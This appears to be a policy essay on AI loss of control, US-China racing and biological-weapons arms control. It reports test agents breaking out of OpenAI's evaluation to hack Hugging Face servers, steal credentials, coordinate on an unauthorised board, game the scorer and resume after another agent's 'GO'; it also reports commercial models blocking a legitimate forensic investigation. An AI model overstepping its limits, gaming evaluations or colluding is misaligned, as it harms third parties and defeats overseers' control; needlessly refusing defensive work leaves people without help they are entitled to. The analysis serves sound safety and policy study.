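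AI companies now give less weight in their safety policies to an AI's ability to replicate itself. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped it from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The most serious public case of agents escaping their developer's restrictions happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face's servers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account.

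The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and passwords. Other agents took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the incident at OpenAI with two METR researchers, counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board to share what they had found. He also reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents spent days trying to trick the system that scored the test.

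Much of this effort didn't even help the agents cheat, since most of them already had the answers they needed. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found the answers. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the hacking was unethical.

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its servers and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. It later found that its existing monitoring, which it had not used on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

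According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and access keys, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. It found no sign that anyone had altered the models and datasets it hosts for the public. OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible, moved staff to safety and security work, and paused part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described the cost and research delays as significant, but neither company has said how much the incident cost.

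Neither account describes a model copying its own weights out of OpenAI, so the incident was not a case of autonomous replication. But it showed that agents can do serious damage outside their developer's control without replicating.

Governments face the same problem when they test models themselves. On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run one cybersecurity task 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment before OpenAI released it. The model took unauthorised action more often than OpenAI's earlier models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

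For several days Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. Hugging Face and the agents' owner both had American offices and an interest in resolving the incident. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a government could mistake an AI failure for a hostile act and retaliate. This danger gives Washington and Beijing a reason to want prompt warning of accidents, even if they disagree about the risk of human extinction. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents.

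### Did a Chinese model help contain the attack?

Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used the model, GLM-5.2, to detect the attack and understand its scope. Hugging Face describes a smaller role for the model. It says that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion, but doesn't name the model used for that monitoring. It says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, which took hours instead of days and showed which passwords and keys the agents had touched.

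The claim about containment has some basis, because such an analysis would help with the clean-up, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models". But Hugging Face does not credit GLM-5.2 with stopping the agents, and the documented claim is that it helped investigators understand the attack.

The episode also did not involve cooperation between the United States and China. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the Chinese model on its own computers, so nobody in China had to agree or even know. The episode is better evidence that open-weight models are useful for defense, which anyone negotiating an agreement to restrict them would have to take into account.

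### Would a state release AI that it could not recall?

The OpenAI agents escaped by accident, but a government might release self-spreading agents on purpose, as a weapon, and then lose control of them. This is the strongest reason to doubt that states' desire to keep AI under human control will stop them from causing a loss of control.

Self-spreading weapons have gone beyond their targets before. NotPetya, a suspected Russian cyberattack in 2017, began with an update to Ukrainian tax software. The malware spread to companies such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk, where it disabled computers, and also reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House said in 2018 that the attack had caused billions of dollars of damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas.

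The attackers may have misjudged how far NotPetya would spread, or they may not have cared. Either way, people working for a major government released malware they could not call back, and it hurt organisations in their own country.

NotPetya followed fixed instructions, so defenders could study how it spread and block it, but an AI-driven worm could look for another way in. Air and colleagues argue that groups working for governments have reason to want one, whether to attack an enemy, gather intelligence, evade sanctions, or keep access to a network while defenders try to remove them. Criminals have some of the same reasons. No government is known to have released such a worm, and the laboratory tests show only that parts of one work under easy conditions.

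A state that built a worm would want to be able to stop it, but would not want its enemy to be able to. These aims conflict. A worm that receives commands from a central server is easier to recall, but defenders can find the server and cut the connection. A worm that carries its own AI model and needs no outside commands can survive that, but it can also keep running after its makers lose contact with it.

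Attackers can build limits into the weapon instead. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, spread to computers in many countries but did physical damage only where it found the equipment it was designed to attack. Its makers also set a date after which it would stop spreading. Fixed code carries out such limits reliably, but AI agents may not. In the OpenAI incident, one agent recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted the message "GO", and the first treated this as permission to continue. A commander would have good reason to distrust a weapon that another agent, or an enemy, could persuade to disobey orders.

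Fear of damage at home should also restrain the United States and China, whose economies depend on computer networks, but it would do much less to restrain a country with few networks. A government that expected to lose a war, and perhaps to fall, might see an advantage in an AI agent that would keep attacking after nobody could recall it. Such a government would come close to wanting loss of control, though only as a threat or as revenge.

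For now, an escaped weapon of this kind would probably cause a damaging outbreak that defenders could eventually end, which would not meet the stricter definition of loss of control. Such an outbreak could come closer to meeting it as models improve and more computers can run them.

The weapons objection therefore narrows the claim that no state wants AI beyond human control, but does not defeat it. Neither the United States nor China has shown any sign of wanting AI systems that its own people cannot stop, and both have their own reasons to prevent accidents like the one at OpenAI. But a state may want a weapon that risks the same outcome, especially if it thinks the risk is small. The two governments could agree on how companies should contain agents during tests without restricting these weapons. Promising not to release self-spreading agents would be a bigger concession, because it would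 limit something their hacking units may want to use.

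## Can states guard against loss of control without slowing down?

Some precautions against loss of control, such as reporting accidents and isolating test computers, involve little sacrifice for a government. But nobody yet knows how to keep far more capable systems under control, and finding out may require slowing down.

The table ranks five measures by how much each would hold a state back, from least to most. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured these effects.

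| Measure | What a state gives up | Would it act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling others about incidents | Some embarrassment, and perhaps clues about its systems | Yes, if a rival could mistake the accident for an attack |
| Sharing test methods | Some know-how that could also improve the rival's models | Often, because it makes accidents abroad less likely |
| Common standards for testing and containment | Money, and weeks of delay | Largely, and both powers already do some of this |
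| Limits on AI systems that carry out AI research | Possibly years of progress | Unlikely |
| A pause in developing more advanced AI | All progress on the most advanced models, including civilian benefits | Only briefly, after a serious incident |

### Reporting, testing and containment

A government that reports an AI accident may reveal weaknesses in its companies' security. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident and take questions. The briefing would reveal little, because OpenAI has published its own account. A government would be much less willing to report an accident in a secret military programme, since the report would reveal the programme.

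Test methods are a little more sensitive. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes that the two countries share ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators. Some of these tests also give hints about how to build those abilities. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and argues that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even an adversary to use it.

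This kind of sharing can make sense even if the other side shares nothing in return. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might publish research on controlling AI whether or not China does the same, partly because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models that people use everywhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of AI, and compares such sharing to the American disclosure of locks on nuclear weapons.

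The Chinese and American governments already impose some testing at home. China requires companies to register and test their models, and Sheehan writes that its rules did not dramatically slow innovation. But its early rules were mainly about controlling information online, so they are weak evidence that strict tests for catastrophic risks would also cause little delay. In 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from the framework it used for American ones. This suggests that states will accept delays of a few weeks for their own companies even when foreign competitors don't face them.

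Sheehan calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each state takes the steps it considers necessary for its own security and tells the other about them without bargaining. Sheehan acknowledges that this might not be enough as the technology advances.

### Automated research and a pause

Limits on AI systems that carry out AI research would slow states down much more. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, ten years of AI development would take one year. The result could be superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

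Hendrycks and colleagues think that people would probably lose control of automated research if they ran it at full speed. Current safeguards are unreliable, and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. But that speed also makes it attractive to governments, and a state that gave it up alone could fall years behind in a single year.

Companies in the United States and China are moving toward automating AI development. The Center for American Progress notes that a leading American developer says its models already help to develop their successors. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A government could choose a milder limit, such as letting AI systems write code and run experiments but requiring people to approve each new training run. This would slow development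 less but leave more of the danger in place.

A pause has the greatest drawbacks, because it also delays medical and economic benefits. Companies have sometimes paused for their own reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the incidents of July 2026. Both largely resumed training once they had strengthened their safeguards. But nobody knows how long a pause would last if it had to continue until scientists could control superintelligence, and a state would be very unlikely to accept one unless its rivals stopped too.

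### How a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why competitors take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability score between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

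A team receives 1 if it builds a working system and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working system, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. Both begin with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01:

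- Its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008.
- The chance of disaster if it wins also rises by one percentage point. It would win half the time anyway, so this costs it 0.005.

Each team gains by cutting safety, so both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are both 0.005. The race then has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, although both teams could have chosen complete safety. With n teams, safety settles at s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

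Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more about each other. The table applies them to several cases.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
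| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other, and when success depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Research that makes precautions quicker to apply should also reduce the advantage of skipping them, which is another reason to share it.

The race is more dangerous when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. If enmity (e) is 1 and the leading team knows it is ahead by only 0.2, it has to keep its safety level down to 0.2, because at any higher level its rival could overtake it by taking even fewer precautions. A team that knows it is weak also has little to lose by taking risks. When enmity is low, though, the race can be safer if all teams know everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

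This result seems to count against openness between rivals about their capabilities. Sheehan argues for more openness about safety practices, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume that it has none. Governments could share test methods while saying little about how close their companies are to a breakthrough. But they cannot always separate safety information from capability information, since a report on an accident like the one at Hugging Face also shows what the agents can do.

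The model assumes that a team can always make its system completely safe by working more slowly. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, however slowly they work, slowing down helps only when researchers use the extra time to find out.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at all tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from what its supporters believe: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that if these assumptions are true, a race creates three dangers:

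- **War.** A rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have good reason to attack the project, or steal from it, before it succeeded.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require a very fast jump in ability, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
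- **Tyranny at home.** The few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over everyone else in their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs, arranged here to match their description. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

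Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, so a state would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. This threshold is low almost entirely because mutual restraint is assigned a value of 10. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the state would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were worth less than 2, racing would always be the better choice and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

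Another of their examples shows how a government could choose to race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. It would hold back if it put its own chance of losing control at 30%, or if an agreement cut the chance of China building to 5%.

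Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument depends on the belief in a decisive advantage, which makes a disaster both worse and more likely. The argument is strong against a crash programme to seize such an advantage, but weaker against ordinary competition, in which companies keep improving commercial models and no government ever decides to race for superintelligence. Ordinary competition may be closer to the present situation. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and they point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.

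Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. That expectation is doubtful now that the most capable public models are commercial products.

### How bad would a disaster have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to allow for a disaster much worse than defeat. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of disaster. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, both states lose C.

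A state will join a pause that its rival is already observing if

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1

Here r is the 15% risk and L is the chance that the state would lose if both made the same choice. B measures the head start from racing and equals r divided by σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The table uses σ = 0.1, one of the values that Roussel and colleagues examine. The winner takes everything (W = 1) in every row except the second.

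| Minimum cost of disaster (C) at which a state pauses | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, half the winner's advantage (W = 0.5) | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Leader with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Follower with a 27% chance of winning | 2.8 | 13.4 |

If equal rivals rate the harm from disaster at 5, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race otherwise. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. If a leader and a follower both rate the harm at 2, the leader would want a joint pause, but the follower would rather race because a pause would preserve the leader's advantage. The leader would then race too.

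Beliefs about probability matter just as much. If a government expects the same head start from racing but thinks the risk is 1.5% instead of 15%, the minimum cost in the first column rises from 1.6 to about 25 for equal rivals. A government that takes human extinction seriously might still put the cost above 25, but one that pictures an expensive computer outage would not.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would make a pause more likely. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that the danger is real, though governments have reacted to them differently.

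### Views in the United States and China

People who worry about AI often reason that America must slow down, that it can do so only if China does, and that China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) found that many people in the AI industry repeat this argument while admitting they know little about China.

Americans disagree about whether to slow AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, House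 Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

The Center for American Progress proposes that the two governments define which threats from advanced AI would justify slowing down, and set up a working group on how each uses tests and restrictions to do so. Neither would have to slow down yet, so both would give up little, and the work could prepare them to act quickly after a worse accident.

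Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Even the narrower ban would impose one of the measures in the ranking that slow AI development the most, and an American law could not by itself stop Chinese developers.

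The Chinese government reacted angrily when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an AI slowdown in an essay on 12 September. A foreign ministry spokesperson described the essay as "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

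Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official criticism was mostly about how Amodei described China and much less about slowing down. They found scepticism among Chinese technology and policy experts about his motives and the feasibility of a slowdown, but some influential policy experts privately expressed interest in the idea. These private conversations cannot show how common such interest is, but they count against the claim that China has rejected any slowdown.

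Chinese state media also accept that the danger is shared. An expert quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) said that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks. jacquesthibs reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival, but the journal did not call for slowing down.

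This is roughly how the follower behaves in Roussel and colleagues' model. China is behind, so a pause now would preserve the American lead, and chip controls would help widen it. Beijing can take the danger seriously and still refuse those terms. An offer that left out the chip controls would be a better test of whether China would slow down.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary pause to fail, because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and neither side could check what the other was doing in secret. They propose that states rely on threats instead. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and they would have reason to do so whether they expected it to succeed or to end in loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War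 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference, such as hackers spoiling a training run. The attacker could then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally to missiles. Defence would be difficult because a large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments place data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project.

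*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat of attack alone could lead countries to hold back their own AI projects, and that this situation may arise by default, without any agreement.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a rival's project. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they do not rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote a 2025 essay titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Katzke and Futerman expect much the same attacks as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but count them among the dangers of a race.

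Deterrence also needs a line that both sides can recognise. Companies automate their research gradually, inside data centres that also serve ordinary customers, which is harder to spot than a missile launch. A government might therefore strike too late, or attack a project that posed no special danger. Sabotage could also cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because tampering with a model's training data might leave the model working but misaligned.

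Deterrence seems easier to arrange than a pause because no state has to promise anything, but it carries a greater risk of war. It would also give both powers another reason to keep hackers inside each other's data centres and power grids, which would make cyber offence harder to limit.

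## How firm is the renunciation of biological weapons?

Biological weapons come second in the common ranking because nearly every state has promised not to have them. No comparable promise covers hacking or advanced AI. But if governments gave up biological weapons mainly because they had little use for them, they might break that promise if a technology made the weapons useful.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

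The Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had 189 members in December 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), though SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190. The members include the United States, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Israel has never signed, and Egypt and Syria signed but did not ratify.

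Members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) unless the type and amount are justified by medicine, protection or some other peaceful use. They may not build equipment to deliver germs or toxins as weapons, and they must destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use.

The treaty bans germs according to their purpose, not by listing them. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that it also covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet, so the ban already applies to a weapon made from an AI-designed virus. The drawback is that outsiders have to judge a laboratory's intent, which its equipment may not reveal.

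The Biological Weapons Convention reaffirms the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using biological weapons but does not itself ban their use. It also allows research on defence against biological attack, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains. This research can involve growing the same germs that an attacker would use.

Nobody inspects the members. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. Members are also supposed to report every year on their laboratories and defensive programmes. A little over 110 did so in 2024, a record, but about 40% did not. No international body checks the reports.

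### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The United States built biological weapons from the Second World War until 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced them. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Nixon said that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. The policy review behind his decision gave more practical reasons:

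- **Doubtful value in battle.** Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and wind or sunlight can ruin an attack. A contagious disease could also spread to the attacker's own troops. American tests in the Pacific had shown that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas, so officials did not doubt that the weapons could kill. They doubted that commanders could rely on them.
- **A nuclear alternative.** The United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need germs to deter one.
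- **Fear of arming weaker states.** Nuclear weapons were expensive, and few countries could build them. Biological weapons might one day give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, argued that the United States had little to gain from developing such weapons and much to lose if others copied them.

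The case for renunciation was not obvious to everyone, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep some biological capability. Nixon also faced public anger over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing biological weapons was a popular step that did not affect the war.

Nixon kept the weapons that the armed forces valued more. The same announcement ruled out using lethal chemical weapons first but let the United States keep its stockpile, and American forces went on using tear gas and herbicides. The treaty also dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, an approach that Britain had proposed in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1971. A ban on chemical weapons, with inspections, took another two decades to negotiate.

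Limiting the treaty to biological weapons made agreement possible because it left out the weapons armies most wanted to keep. It also allowed the United States to accept a treaty without inspections, because the country had already decided to give up biological weapons and expected a cheat to gain little from them. The renunciation was still worthwhile, since it destroyed weapons and ended a large programme. But it shows that a great power will give up a weapon when doing so suits its interests, and gives little indication of what the same power would do if its interests changed.

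### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders made the opposite decision from Nixon, although they also had nuclear weapons as an alternative and should have had similar doubts about using germs in battle. Soon after signing the Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, which prepared smallpox for use as a weapon and tried to make plague resistant to antibiotics.

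In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but some American scientists, including Meselson, thought the meat explanation was plausible. The cause remained in dispute for more than a decade, until a team led by Meselson went to the city after the Soviet collapse and showed that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the plant.

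Outsiders learned the programme's true size mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end.

Former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States could not easily prove it had stopped. Cheating in secret was also attractive because Soviet commanders would be preparing weapons against a country that had given up its own. Nixon's reasons therefore did not lead every nuclear power to his conclusion.

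### Who is accused today?

The US State Department (2025) reports each year on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. Its April 2025 report, covering 2024, lists four countries under the Convention.

| Country | US finding | Some of the reasons given | The country's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Inherited the Soviet programme; is renovating a former weapons institute at Sergiyev Posad | Reports "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research |
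| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Can produce and genetically engineer germs | Reported in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to declare, and has filed no report since |
| China | Past activities raise concerns; may not have eliminated an old programme | Military research on toxins; two weapons plants it never declared | Supports complete prohibition and reports every year |
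| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Military-linked research on toxins and on substances that regulate the body | Has said that it has no defensive programme, only some defensive studies |

The State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of having biological weapons programmes now. It believes China had one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, several years after China joined the treaty in 1984, but it does not conclude that China has one today. It also says China could probably use public AI tools in work relevant to biological weapons, which is a judgement about ability and not evidence that China is doing so. It does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered researchers to keep a weapons option open, and it finds permitted and forbidden research hard to tell apart.

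The public findings include little of the evidence behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for this. The United States has a mixed record with such accusations. In 1984 it formally and correctly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but in 2003 it wrongly claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Although outsiders cannot prove what happens inside Russia's main military laboratories, the accusation against Russia deserves more weight than most, because the Soviet programme certainly existed and Russia has never opened those laboratories to outsiders.

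Russia rejects the findings. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed an earlier edition as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence. She also accused Washington, which had declared itself in full compliance in that edition, of hiding its own imperfect compliance.

Russia has accused the United States of carrying out military biological work in Ukraine, where American money has supported laboratories since the 2000s. Washington says the laboratories study and contain disease. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. In June 2026 the Russian military said that papers released by Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence,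 proved that Ukraine had broken the Convention, according to Feshchuk's article for the Russian state outlet Vesti, *US National Intelligence Documents Confirm Kyiv's Violation of the Bioweapons Convention*. Chinese officials have called for an investigation of Fort Detrick, the US Army's centre for biological defence research in Maryland.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, describes the Russian claims about Ukraine as disinformation. But the treaty gives an accused country no good way to clear itself, because a guilty country would also deny the charge and the treaty doesn't require either to admit inspectors.

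None of these governments claims a right to biological weapons. States with nuclear weapons openly defend them as a deterrent, while a state with a biological programme has to hide it. Secrecy makes the programme harder to run and prevents the state from displaying the weapons to frighten an enemy, so the ban has some effect even on states that break it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared.

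Rivalry seems to weaken that restraint. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews 35 years of American assessments and finds that Moscow's violations of arms control agreements rose and fell with tension between the great powers. Ford was a senior State Department official reviewing his own government's accusations, so this is not independent evidence. If he is right, the promise not to use biological weapons is least reliable when tension is high, which is also when rivals most need it.

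### The failed inspection protocol

After the Cold War, governments tried to add inspections to the treaty. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. The draft would have required members to declare their most relevant sites, such as vaccine plants and defensive laboratories. A small international staff would have visited some of these sites routinely and investigated suspected violations.

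In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft. American officials argued that the visits would expose defence work and commercial secrets without catching a determined cheat. Russian officials had visited Pfizer plants in 1994, under a separate arrangement meant to settle doubts about the Soviet programme, and the American drug industry did not want such visits to become routine.

Critics suspected that Washington was also protecting its own secret projects. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed several of them. One, called Bacchus, tested whether anyone would notice a Pentagon team buying ordinary commercial equipment and building a small plant in Nevada that could have made anthrax. The plant made only a harmless relative of the bacterium. The project supported the American argument that inspectors could easily miss a small plant, but it also showed why other countries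 might want to look more closely at American defensive research.

UN inspections in Iraq suggest that inspections can be useful. Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme, but the inspectors found that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. However, the inspectors had much greater powers than the protocol would have granted, because Iraq had lost a war.

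The protocol might have made violators more likely to be caught, even if it could not guarantee detection. The Bush administration judged it inadequate compared with reliable verification, while the protocol's supporters compared it with having no inspections at all. Fluegel writes that verification talks have largely stagnated since then, and that some experts increasingly believe true verification is impossible.

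### Trump's proposal to use AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was surprising because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant". In October the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it wanted to develop modern tools, especially AI, for enforcement and verification.

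Trump also said that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, a reference to the theory that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. He was thus inviting cooperation while accusing China, the country whose cooperation would matter most.

Little followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes an American event for diplomats in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, listed ways AI could help: preparing the yearly reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains, detecting outbreaks early, tracing an attack to its source and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no written proposal to the meeting.

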